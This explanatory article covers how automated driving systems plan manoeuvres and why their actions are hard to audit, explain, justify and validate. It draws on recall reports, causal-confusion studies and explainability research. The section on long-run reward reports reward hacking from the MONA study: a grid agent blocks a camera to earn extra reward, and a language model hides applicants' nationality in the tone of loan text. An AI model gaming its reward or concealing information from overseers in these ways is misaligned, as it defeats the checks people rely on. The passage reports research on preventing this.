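# Justifying and validating the actions of self-driving vehicles

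## How a self-driving system chooses its next action

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle that a computer steers, accelerates and brakes for all or part of a trip. Engineers and regulators call the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task an automated driving system, or ADS. An active ADS chooses the vehicle's path and speed many times a second. After a crash, a traffic offence or an odd stop in the middle of the road, somebody may ask whether its action was justified. The answer depends on how the system chooses an action and on what counts as an action.

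### Who is driving

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from the engineering society SAE International, provides the usual vocabulary and sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human drives. The system steers or controls speed at Level 1 and does both at Level 2, while the human watches the road and corrects the system's errors. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the whole driving task while engaged, and only such a system counts as an automated driving system (ADS). Level 3 still relies on a person who can take over when the system signals them to. At Level 4, the system must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself, and anyone on board is a passenger. Level 5 removes the remaining limits on where and when the system can drive.

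A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions for which its maker designed it. One ODD might cover only freeways in slow traffic and fair weather. The ODD matters for judging actions because a vehicle can handle a situation well even though it should not have been driving itself in those conditions.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system. According to Tesla's *Article 39* page, it was used for nearly 2 billion miles in 2025, always with a human as the driver. The taxi company Waymo operates at Level 4 and reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). Under the UN regulation on driver assistance, published in the European Union's legal database, EUR-Lex, assistance systems "support – but do not replace"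 the driver, and only an automated driving system (ADS) may let the driver stop attending to the road.

A driving system's level of automation depends on its design, regardless of what people do in the car. SAE International points out that a driver who ignores the road while a Level 1 system controls the speed is still the driver. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intends the system to do, rather than on a measurement of how well the system drives. The SAE standard describes only technical roles, so a court can divide legal responsibility differently.

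### One planning cycle

Suppose an ADS is driving at 50 km/h along a two-lane street, and a city bus has stopped at the kerb ahead.

The cycle starts when cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data. Perception software turns the data into something like a list of objects, such as a stationary bus 60 metres ahead, a cyclist behind it and an oncoming car. The system also has to work out its own position, using satellite navigation and often a detailed map. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) calls these two jobs perception and localisation, and places planning and control after them.

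Then the system predicts what the others will do over the next several seconds. The oncoming car will probably keep to its lane. The bus may stay where it is or pull out. Someone the sensors cannot yet detect may step into the road in front of the bus. The system bases every plan on these predictions.

The driving policy is the part of the system that chooses the vehicle's next action based on what the vehicle perceives. It usually outputs a plan, also called a trajectory, which is a sequence of future positions and speeds. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes how the software of Aurora, a self-driving truck company, produces one. The software proposes a broad set of possible behaviours, scores each of them, starts to follow the one with the highest score, and repeats the process with new sensor data many times per second. For the bus, the proposals might include stopping behind it,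 creeping past, and passing at full speed with two wheels over the centre line. The software proposes only paths that the truck can physically drive. Subtler requirements, such as not escaping one collision by causing another, are applied during scoring.

Aurora's software learns most of its scoring from recordings of expert human drivers. In the model that Bagnell describes, a score and a probability are two forms of the same quantity. Written out, the probability that an expert would drive path τ in scene c is

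P(τ | c) = exp(R(τ, c)) / Σ exp(R(τ′, c)),

where R is the score and the sum runs over all the proposed paths τ′. Training adjusts R until the paths that the experts really drove come out as the most probable. If one path scores a single point higher than another, the model treats it as about 2.7 times as likely. So a high score means roughly "a good driver would probably do this". That is useful evidence about safety but a different claim, and it is weakest in situations that good drivers hardly ever meet. For some of those, such as a car coming the wrong way down an interstate, Aurora's engineers write fixed constraints by hand.

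Autoware, an open-source driving system, runs its learned planner ten times a second by default. The planning horizon, or how far ahead in time a plan reaches, is about four seconds in NAVSIM and eight seconds in nuPlan, two widely used research benchmarks. At 50 km/h, an eight-second plan covers about 110 metres, but with ten plans a second, the vehicle drives only the first 1.4 metres before a new plan replaces the old one. The vehicle therefore never carries out most of any plan in the form the system chose, which is one reason plans are hard to audit.

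### Modular and end-to-end designs

In a modular system, engineers build a separate part for each step of the cycle, and each part passes a readable result to the next. Most early self-driving vehicles were modular, including Boss, which won a US government contest in 2007 by driving 97 km in an urban setting (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, 2021). An end-to-end model is a single learned model that turns sensor data into a plan or a control command.

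Developers moved towards the second design for practical reasons. Engineers choose the intermediate descriptions in a modular system by hand, and these may not be the ones needed for driving. A mistake in one part also spreads to the parts after it. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, who said that the company used to prefer the modular approach "because it was so much easier to debug", but found it very hard to write human values down as code.

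Anyone can inspect Autoware, so it is a convenient example of what a reviewer can learn about a self-driving system's choices. According to Autoware's *Architecture 2.0*, the default in version 2.0.0 is still a modular stack with a rule-based planner. An outsider with access to the messages between its parts can see which objects and traffic lights the software has recognised and which path a planning module has set for the vehicle to follow next. The planning modules also publish "planning factors", which give the reason a module stops, slows, shifts or turns the vehicle. The types listed on Autoware's *Planning factors* page include a lane change, a stop before merging and a change of path to avoid an obstacle.

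Even here, the account is incomplete. The list includes a type for slowing down to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, which is surely one of the most common things a car does in traffic, but no module in version 2.0 sends it. The module that keeps the distance labels its behaviour "unknown", and the default software then skips the entry. A modular design makes readable reasons possible, but someone still has to write each one.

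The same project offers, as a separate package, an end-to-end model, a single network that turns six camera images into trajectories. The rest of the software receives candidate paths directly from this network, with no planning module to attach a reason such as "avoiding an obstacle". End-to-end models generally lack the clear interfaces that let engineers test one module at a time, as *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) explains. Some of them output more than a path. The planner in *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, 2026) generates candidate trajectories and gives each one readable sub-scores for qualities such as safety and efficiency. But the network learns those sub-scores by imitating a reference scorer, so a good safety score is a prediction that may be wrong.

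Many current systems combine readable parts with opaque ones. Autoware's optional learned planner, for example, follows the design in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng et al., 2025). It is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and refines it into a trajectory. Its inputs are readable (tracked objects, traffic signals, a map and a route), and so are its outputs (the vehicle's own path and the predicted movements of other road users). The computation between them is opaque, and because the starting noise is random, the same scene can produce a different plan on a second run.

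Autoware's documents also show that a system may not yet choose among several proposals, even if its design calls for it. The planned design has a selector that would discard unsafe candidates and rank the others, but version 2.0.0 does not launch it yet. The learned planner makes one candidate by default, and a validator checks it before the controller follows it. Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface* justifies such checks on the grounds that it is difficult to verify whether the paths from a black-box network are safe.

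Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a more elaborate mixture. Waymo trains the whole model end to end, so that training can use errors in the final plan to correct every earlier stage. The model still outputs explicit objects, their attributes and road elements, along with predictions and trajectories. A separate onboard layer then verifies each trajectory. In its 2026 article, Waymo says this layer checks plans against physical limits and traffic laws, and calls it a "hard backstop", though the layer is partly a learned system.

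Those explicit outputs may not fully explain a decision, because the components of Waymo's model also pass each other embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that carry learned information without labels. A plan can therefore depend on something that isn't in the list of objects. Anyone can download Autoware, but outsiders can see Waymo's intermediate outputs only if Waymo shares them.

### What counts as an action

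In the bus example, "action" can mean at least three things: a control command, such as turning the wheel two degrees to the left; the path the vehicle intends to follow over the next several seconds; or the manoeuvre of passing the stopped bus. For human driving, SAE International similarly distinguishes operational effort (split-second corrections to steering and braking) from tactical effort (deciding whether and when to overtake, and choosing a speed).

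When a self-driving vehicle passes a bus, a reviewer who has only the commands can check whether the steering stayed within the vehicle's limits and whether the vehicle followed its plan. A command to turn the wheel two degrees doesn't show that there was a bus. With the path, the reviewer can check how much room the vehicle planned to leave, its planned speed at the front corner of the bus, and whether it could have stopped for someone stepping out. To judge whether the vehicle should have passed or waited, the reviewer has to examine the choice of manoeuvre.

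Judgements of a command, a path and a manoeuvre can also conflict. Hard braking looks bad as a command but may be the best part of the manoeuvre. Conversely, every path may leave a proper gap while the manoeuvre is a mistake, because it puts the vehicle on the wrong side of the road with an oncoming car and no space to return to.

Passing a bus might take ten seconds, or a hundred planning cycles at Autoware's default rate. A modular planner may mark the manoeuvre explicitly, as Autoware's does when it reports that it is avoiding an obstacle. An end-to-end model that outputs only paths may never make a single choice to pass the bus, and a reviewer has to reconstruct the manoeuvre from a hundred successive plans.

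Some choices are made outside all three units. SAE International's definition of the driving task excludes strategic decisions, such as whether to travel and by which route, although a taxi fleet may automate these too. If a fleet's software sends cars past a school at closing time, a review of how each car drove will not cover that decision.

### Who asks for an account

Zablocki and colleagues divide the people who need explanations into three groups. Users and citizens need to be able to trust the vehicle, designers and certifiers look for its weaknesses, and courts, regulators and insurers have to settle liability. A finer division is more useful for driving decisions.

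| Who asks | What they want to know | What they need to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Approval authority | Does the system drive safely enough to go on public roads, and does it stay that way? | Behaviour over many trips and tests |
| Crash investigator | What did the system detect, predict and plan before the impact, and what went wrong? | Paths and commands, moment by moment |
| Court | Did the driving fall short of the legal standard, and who is liable? | The manoeuvre, with the records behind it |
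| Police officer | Which traffic rule did the vehicle break, and who answers for it? | The manoeuvre |
| Passenger | Why have we stopped, and what happens next? | The manoeuvre, in a few words |
| Injured person | Why did the vehicle not avoid me, and who will compensate me? | The path and the alternatives to it |

Unlike the others, the approval authority assesses a system rather than a single event, so it can be right to approve a system that later does something indefensible. UN News (2026) reported in June that the new UN regulation on automated driving requires performance at least as good as that of a competent human driver, and that manufacturers have to support their case with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads.

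Passengers need the least detail, but they need it soonest. The user studies that Zablocki and colleagues review found that an explanation increases trust more when it comes before the vehicle acts, and that too much information can make people anxious. Autoware's *Vehicle monitoring* page suggests showing passengers the reason for a stop, which the planning factors can supply. A court, by contrast, may want an exhaustive account after the event, perhaps including the data the developer used to train the model.

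A police officer who stops a driverless car has no driver to question. SAE International lists dealing with law enforcement among the fleet operator's functions, so a company has to answer the officer's questions, probably through someone who was not watching the car at the time.

The injured person fits least well into the three groups. Zablocki and colleagues group pedestrians with passengers as people who need to trust the vehicle, but a pedestrian hit by the vehicle needs evidence strong enough to support a claim. The manufacturer or operator will usually hold that evidence. The UN regulation requires an onboard data storage system, with safety-relevant data available for oversight, according to UN News, but an authority's access to the data does not by itself give the injured person a copy.

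## Why a plan several steps long is hard to audit

Even an investigator who has all the sensor data, commands and plans that a self-driving vehicle stored before a crash will find it hard to work out why the vehicle acted as it did. A plan consists mostly of guesses about the next several seconds, and the vehicle never acts on most of them. A left turn across traffic illustrates most of the difficulties.

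### Two plans with the same first half second

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A car has to turn left across an oncoming lane. Its planner counts a collision as 1,000 units of cost and waiting for a later gap as 20. If p is the probability of a collision, turning costs 1,000p on average, so the system turns whenever it puts p below 0.02. (That threshold is absurdly high. No regulator would put up with a car that crashed on nearly one turn in fifty.)

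The planner has two plans to choose from. In both, the car creeps forward for half a second, then either accelerates through the turn or stops and waits. Steering, speed and position are identical during the creep, so a reviewer who sees only that half second cannot tell the plans apart.

The choice between turning and waiting depends on the estimate of p. At 0.015, turning carries a penalty of 15 units, which is lower than the penalty for waiting. At 0.025, the penalty for turning rises to 25, and the system waits. A shift of one percentage point reverses the decision but doesn't change the first half second of the plan.

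If the car also stores its plans, the reviewer can see which one it was following, but not whether 0.015 was a reasonable estimate of the collision risk. A single turn can't show this, because it either ends in a collision or doesn't. Over 1,000 turns that the system rated alike, a true probability of 0.015 would produce about 15 collisions and 0.025 about 25, and chance alone moves either count by four or five. Even 1,000 turns would therefore only just separate the two estimates, and at realistic crash rates it would take far more.

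In some planners, the executed command doesn't come from any single plan. The controller in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) makes many random variations on its current plan, simulates each one and averages them. A variation with cost S gets a weight proportional to exp(−S/β), where β sets how strongly the average favours low-cost plans. The car applies only the first command of the averaged plan. If some variations go and others wait, the average can be a slow creep that few of them contained. The reason for the creep is then spread across many simulated futures, most of which will never happen.

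The number of possible futures also makes a long plan hard to audit. If the car has five options every half second (say, brake hard, brake gently, hold its speed, accelerate gently, accelerate hard), then five seconds of driving allow 5^10, or 9,765,625, different sequences. Any first step, such as the creep, begins 1,953,125 of them. A reviewer who spent one second on each of the 9.8 million sequences would need 113 days. These figures cover only the car's own actions. If a single oncoming driver can either yield or carry on at each step, the total rises to ten billion.

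No planner evaluates every possible variation of a plan. Mustafa and colleagues group similar variations and predict the traffic's response once per group, and Aurora's software scores only its own proposals. These shortcuts make planning feasible, but a reviewer checking whether the car had a better option has to consider plans the system never generated, which have no stored scores.

### Predictions that depend on the plan

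The oncoming driver in the example can see the car creeping forward and may slow down in response. Mustafa and colleagues describe this problem as circular, because the car needs a prediction to plan, but the right prediction depends on which plan the car follows.

Engineers can predict the traffic first, as if the car had no effect on it. Such planners tend to be too cautious, and in dense traffic they may never find a gap. Engineers can instead predict a separate response to each candidate plan. That produces bolder driving, but the planner may then choose a plan that works only if other drivers get out of the way. Mustafa and colleagues compared five versions of their planner in simulation, with 20 runs per scenario and simulated drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative.

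| How the planner predicts other vehicles | Collisions when merging from an on-ramp | Collisions in left turns | Deadlocks in left turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before planning, ignoring the car's effect on them | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| In response to the plan from the previous cycle | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| In response to each candidate plan, most likely reaction only | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| In response to each candidate plan, several reactions with fixed probabilities | 3 | 2 | 6 |
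| In response to each candidate plan, several reactions with updated probabilities | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With 20 runs, a difference of one or two collisions means little, so the left-turn columns are weak evidence for any ranking. The on-ramp results are more informative. Mustafa and colleagues attribute the collisions there to planners overestimating how willing the approaching driver was to yield.

A prediction about how another driver will respond to the car is hard to audit because it can help make itself true. Suppose the car pulls out because it predicts that an oncoming driver will brake, and she does. The log then contains a correct prediction, but she may have braked because the car left her no choice, and a less attentive driver would have hit it. The log also contains no evidence about how the rejected plan would have turned out, since nobody observed what she would have done if the car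 had waited.

In a driving example from *Dynamic Inference* (2021), a car signals that it is about to cut in, and the driver behind speeds up to close the gap. Because of the signal, a prediction based on that driver's earlier behavior would have been wrong. A model's own actions change the situations it meets, which Zablocki and colleagues give as one reason why its score on recorded data is a poor guide to how it will drive.

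A reviewer could easily miss that creeping forward is also a way to find out whether other drivers will yield. Human drivers inch out partly for this reason, and so does the best planner in the comparison. Its cost function has no term that rewards probing. The behaviour follows from the risk term alone, because the estimated chance of a collision drops once another driver has clearly yielded. The same half second of creeping forward may therefore be the start of a turn, the start of a wait, or a way of finding out which is better.

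### The point of no return

A series of steps that each look harmless can also leave a car with no safe choice. Rough dimensions for the left turn show where this happens.

Suppose that after the creep the car is moving at 2 metres per second, with its front bumper 3 metres short of the oncoming lane, and then accelerates at 2 m/s². If we treat its path across the lane as straight, it has to travel 11 metres to clear the lane: 3 to reach it, 3.5 to cross it and 4.5 for the car's own length. After t seconds of acceleration the car has covered 2t + t² metres, so it enters the lane after 1 second and leaves it after about 2.5 seconds.

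With emergency braking at 8 m/s², the car can still stop short of the oncoming lane until about 0.8 seconds after it begins to accelerate. It is then doing only 13 km/h, and its driving doesn't look reckless. After that, braking would leave it stopped in the lane. Continuing would take another 1.7 seconds to get clear, during which an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 23 metres. If such a car is close enough, the turning car can neither finish nor abandon the manoeuvre safely.

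A reviewer who judges each moment separately will tend to look at the wrong one. The last half second before an impact may contain no mistake, because no good option was left. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which tests whether driving models react to an object placed in their path, gives an idea of how often this can happen. When the object was half a second ahead, constant braking of up to 8 m/s² could not have prevented the collision in 22% of the samples in one test set and 28% in the other. At the longer look-ahead times in the test, braking could always have prevented it. The calculation leaves out steering, so swerving might have prevented a few of the collisions that braking could not.

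Those objects appeared by design, so no earlier decision was to blame for them. In real traffic, an earlier decision is often to blame, and the reviewer has to search backwards for the last moment when the vehicle still had a safe alternative. Safety rules that require a vehicle to have a safe stop available at all times are meant to keep it from passing that moment.

A learned planner may also be unable to plan sensibly once the vehicle is in trouble. The planner in *PlanT 2.0* (2025) was trained only on successful drives, so its training data had no examples of imminent collisions or their aftermath. In simulation, it kept driving normally in these situations, and in numerous cases it kept accelerating after a crash and hit something else. The plans it produced at such moments are nearly useless as evidence of what the vehicle should have done.

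### Cues that merely accompany the right action

The example so far assumes that the system turns or waits because of its estimate of the danger. But a policy that learns from recordings of good drivers can instead come to rely on a cue that accompanies the right action without being the reason for it. Researchers call this causal confusion.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the light learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded braking almost perfectly, and on the road it fails, since the light won't come on until something else applies the brakes. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to learn about pedestrians instead and drives well.

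The experiments used simple control tasks and video games. One network received its own previous action as an extra input. Another received the original input, with random noise in place of the action in some tasks. In Pong, the first network predicted an expert's moves in new recordings better than the second did, but it played the game worse.

De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment by other researchers in the realistic streets of the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's past positions fitted unseen recordings better than one that did not, but it drove worse. It had 6.49 collisions on average against 3.38 for the second network, and needed 2.94 interventions against 1.30. The number of collisions varied a great deal between runs, so that comparison is weak evidence on its own, but the second network also did better on distance driven.

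Causal confusion is a particular problem in plans with several steps, because a vehicle's past actions affect what it observes next. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) describe a clear case from simulation, which they call the inertia problem. In recorded driving, a stopped car is nearly always still stopped a moment later. Their network learned to stay stopped because it was already stopped, and had trouble moving off again. Other policies have learned to repeat their last action. In the left turn, such a policy might continue into the junction mainly because it had already begun to creep forward, and its path would look the same as that of a policy that had judged the gap correctly.

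More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) set the speed input of an end-to-end planner to zero and measured how far its planned path strayed from the one a human had driven. The average error rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres. With a training method designed to remove misleading correlations, the error still rose from 0.54 to 4.80 metres. A planner needs to know its speed, and one that receives a speed of zero ought to plan a shorter path, so the results show that the planner relies heavily on this input but not how much of that reliance is a mistake.

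Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, removed all the other vehicles from recorded scenes and let learned policies drive through the empty streets. The policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though driving should have been easier without traffic. The effect shrank with more training data. The policies had evidently been using the other cars for something besides avoiding them, perhaps as a guide to where the road went.

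A reviewer can't tell from logs whether the network is responding to the true reason for an action or to a cue that accompanies it. In ordinary traffic the two appear together, so the recordings fit both explanations equally well. To separate them, somebody has to change one and leave the other alone. De Haan and colleagues do this by training a network that can run on any subset of its inputs. They then try out different subsets, or ask an expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions.

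Reviewers can run similar experiments on a model's internals. Jeon and colleagues edited a policy's internal prediction of where another vehicle would go, then read the policy's own planned path from a later layer. Across three kinds of model, the planned path changed in 113 of 181 cases. Predictions therefore often influence the plan, but in more than a third of cases editing the prediction made no visible difference. Motzkus and Bernhard studied the internal numbers that an end-to-end model uses to score its candidate paths, and decomposed them into recognisable concepts. They found that suppressing the concepts behind some bad decisions improved measures such as collision avoidance.

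Models that reason in words have this problem too. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, hid objects in videos of accidents and found that these models changed their decisions about as often when the hidden object was irrelevant as when it had caused the accident. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) surveys earlier work and concludes that each known instance of the problem has needed its own fix. The only general remedy it lists is to keep asking an expert for the right action while the policy runs, which is expensive.

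### Strategies learned from long-run reward

Some driving policies learn by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. The policy tries different actions, usually in a simulator, and training strengthens whatever leads to a high total reward over the whole drive. A plan can therefore include a step because of what it makes possible ten steps later, even if nobody looking at that step would guess why it was there.

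A hypothetical driving policy that is rewarded for progress and penalized for collisions might learn to edge so far into junctions that oncoming drivers have to brake for it. The reward would not discourage this, because no collisions occur. Each small movement looks like careful driving on its own, and the movements are intimidating only as a sequence.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls the general problem multi-step reward hacking. It defines this as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and includes at least two steps that are each necessary but not enough alone. A reviewer may fail to recognise such a strategy however carefully they look. The 37th move AlphaGo made in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Failing to understand a move does no harm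 in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. A driving reward only roughly measures good driving, so a baffling move could be brilliant or could be exploiting a gap in the reward.

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a training method that tries to prevent the learning of such strategies without requiring anyone to spot them. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action a in situation s that maximises

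r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards.

MONA deletes the second part and puts a judgement in its place:

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the action will be later on. The policy can still learn to take steps that pay off in the long run, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they should.

One experiment uses a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, so the designers expect the agent to deliver one box. An agent trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. The MONA agent, which optimised one step at a time using the approval score, delivered one box and stopped. When the researchers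 added noise to the approval score, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but they could still find one at which it did so without cheating.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on the grid and on language models that wrote code or reviewed loan applications, but not on cars. We can only guess whether it would help with driving, and there are reasons to expect difficulties.

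To use MONA, someone has to decide how long a step is. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. Half a second of creeping is too short, because an overseer approving it faces the same problem as the reviewer at the start of this section. If the whole left turn is one step, the overseer can judge it well, but MONA then doesn't protect against bad strategies within the turn.

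The approval must also not depend on what happens next. In the loan experiment, a language model first rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality and then made a decision based on the rewritten text. Under ordinary training, it learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the text. MONA prevented this, but the problem returned when the researchers derived the approval from running the rest of the task with a frozen model and scoring the result. The obvious way to approve a driving plan, simulating it and checking whether it ends well, is uncomfortably similar to that method.

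A policy trained with MONA learns only steps an overseer would approve, so it also cannot learn good steps that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues say that a move like AlphaGo's would be difficult or impossible to obtain with MONA, and they don't recommend the method for today's systems. A car might fail to learn an unusual escape, such as accelerating through a closing gap, that is safer than braking. How much this matters depends on how often such escapes exist and how good the overseers are, and nobody seems to have measured either for driving.

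### Whether frequent replanning is enough

An engineer might reply that this overstates the plan's importance, because a system that replans ten times a second isn't committed to anything it predicted for five seconds from now. If a prediction is wrong, a new plan corrects it, and only the next moment of driving has to be safe. Planners could also look less far ahead, which would leave less to audit.

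In the left turn, this reply works well at first. Creeping forward doesn't commit the car to turning. If the oncoming driver speeds up and the estimate of p rises from 0.015 to 0.025, the next plan stops the car short of the lane. It doesn't matter that the reviewer could not tell the two plans apart, because the creep was acceptable under both. After the car begins to accelerate, it still has about eight more chances to revise its plan.

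Then the vehicle passes the point of no return. It will make about 17 more plans before it clears the lane, but none of them can put it back behind the line. The last plan before that point is the one that matters for the audit, and it has to be right about the following 1.7 seconds. Replanning has reduced the number of predictions that need checking, which helps a lot, but the remaining ones determine whether the turn was safe.

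A shorter horizon makes the problem worse here. The car needs about 2.5 seconds to clear the lane once it starts to accelerate. A planner that looked only half a second ahead would detect no collision during the creep, in the first part of the acceleration, or at the moment when stopping became impossible. Its plans would be easy to read but would leave out the oncoming car's arrival.

Replanning also helps only if the predictions change in time. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes a simulated human driver who meets an oncoming car that has crossed into the driver's lane. The simulated driver replans, but keeps predicting that the other car will return to its own side, and goes on braking until a collision is nearly unavoidable. The model reproduced some of the crashes that people had in a driving simulator. Jeon and colleagues found something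 similar in learned policies, where the vehicle about to be hit stood out in the policy's internal predictions only in about the last second. For a collision late in the left turn, one second's notice is too late for the car to stop short of the lane.

On June 3, 2022, a driverless Cruise taxi's decision to brake halfway through a left turn led to a crash. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), an oncoming car was going about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that the car would turn right, into the taxi's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a head-on crash, and the taxi stopped in the junction. The other car went straight instead and hit the taxi's right rear side.

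Cruise said the system had to choose between two risks and took the one less likely to cause a serious collision. Euronews (2022) quotes the US road safety regulator as saying the software could "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path". These accounts can both be true if braking was the best response to a likely right turn but the software overestimated how likely that turn was. Cruise's report gives no probability for the turn, and past experience would have been little help in checking one, because by the company's count this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns.

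## Explaining, justifying and validating an action

Cruise made three kinds of claim about its taxi's crash. It explained the action by saying that the taxi braked because the software predicted a right turn. It tried to justify the action by saying that braking was the less dangerous option. It also counted the driverless left turns completed without another such incident, which is evidence about how safely the system drives in general. Any of these claims could be true while the others were false.

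### Definitions

An explanation is an account of what caused the system to act. It is faithful if the factors it lists did produce the action. A justification shows that an action was acceptable under a stated standard, given the information the system had or should have had at the time. Validation is evidence that a system, or a check on it, meets its safety standard in real use. Explanations and justifications usually concern a particular action, while validation concerns behaviour over many trips.

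People who study automated decisions in other fields separate explanation from justification in much the same way. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard et al., 2026) gives the example of a bank that uses a model to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan. The model starts from a base score of 0.4, adds 0.3 for two recent defaults and 0.2 for a low income, and subtracts 0.1 for a stable job. The total of 0.8 is above the bank's limit, so the bank refuses the loan. This arithmetic accounts for the whole score, but it doesn't show why a low income should count against the applicant, which she may still want to know. According to a survey definition quoted in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), a justification can describe how a decision came about but doesn't have to.

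What a system "should have known" matters because a vehicle can act wrongly whether or not it has detected the relevant facts. Two recall reports that Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, illustrate this. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a car on a faster road may detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping. The software has detected the flooding but responds badly. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars driving at speed into freeway construction zones, in some cases perhaps because the software didn't recognise the zones. A car can't respond to a construction zone it hasn't detected, but a driving system ought to detect a row of cones, so failing to detect one doesn't excuse the action.

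### How the three come apart

The construction zones also supply a case of an action that is explained but unjustified. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo's explanation was that the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or failing to recognise the zone, or both. Suppose its engineers had traced the fault to a single number in the scoring. The explanation would then be excellent, and driving into the construction zone would be just as unacceptable. (In the report itself, the field for the cause is blank.)

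An action can also be justified even if nobody can explain it. For example, an end-to-end model might slow from 50 to 30 km/h beside a row of parked vans outside a school, and its engineers might be unable to work out which input made it slow. Slowing down would still be reasonable if the recording showed that the vans hid the pavement, because the car needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 8.5 metres from 30 km/h, assuming half a second to react and hard braking.

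Justified actions sometimes end badly. For example, a car stops at a red light, and a driver looking at a phone hits it from behind. The Cruise crash may be another example, depending on how likely the right turn really was.

Unjustified actions are easy to miss because they usually end well. Suppose a car overtakes a tractor on a blind bend where it would collide with oncoming traffic once in 200 attempts. The other 199 attempts do not appear in crash statistics, but they are no more acceptable than the one that ends in a collision, since the car had the same information each time.

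Finally, a system can pass validation and still take an unjustified action. Even if Waymo's 200 million autonomous miles proved that its cars crash less often than human drivers, that would not justify seven of them driving between the cones. A few miles of bad driving hardly change an average over such a distance, and no realistic safety standard requires a system to make no mistakes. A prototype with no safety record can also take a justified action, such as stopping at its first red light.

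### Introspective explanations and rationalisations

When a self-driving car tells its passenger that it is slowing down because of parked vans, the explanation may not reflect what made it slow. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) calls an explanation introspective if it draws on the system's internal state and so represents what caused the behaviour. A rationalisation is an account that a person or another model constructs afterwards from the behaviour itself.

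Kim and colleagues built both introspective and rationalising versions of a system that explains a car's actions. Their driving network receives dashcam images ten times a second and outputs an acceleration and a change of course. It gives each region of the image a weight, and a region with zero weight can't affect the output. A second network then writes a sentence explaining the action, such as that the car slows down because it is about to merge with a busy highway. In the introspective versions, the second network either uses the driving network's region weights directly or is penalised during training for weighting regions differently. In the rationalising version, it receives the car's action as input but can base its explanation on any part of the image.

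The shared weights narrow down where in the image to look, but they don't identify the reason for the action. If a red light and a braking car are both in heavily weighted regions, the sentence could mention either.

The training data are also a problem. The writing networks learned from descriptions of 6,984 videos of human driving. Annotators watched these as if they were driving instructors and wrote down what the driver was doing and why. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' reasons are often themselves rationalisations, because they come from an observer instead of the driver. The introspective versions generally matched these human sentences better, so they sound more like an instructor, but this is only weak evidence that they are more faithful.

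In *2.8 Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze note that researchers can test an explanation's faithfulness more directly, for instance by changing the inputs and observing what the system does. In autonomous driving, however, most evaluations have been user studies, which measure qualities such as how clear or plausible people find an explanation.

A rationalisation can still contribute to a justification. Someone who has never looked inside the model might write that the car was right to slow down because the vans hid the pavement. If the facts are correct, that is a good justification. But it doesn't help anyone predict what the car will do next time. If the model actually slowed down because the vans were white, it may drive past a row of blue vans at 50 km/h.

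### Meaningful human control

The model with the white vans lacks reason-responsiveness, an idea the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza developed to explain when people are morally responsible for their actions. Roughly, the process that leads to a person's action must be able to recognise and respond to strong reasons for or against the action in a broad enough range of circumstances. An agoraphobic person who can't go outside to help a stranger may recognise the reason to help, but the phobia makes it extremely hard to act on that reason.

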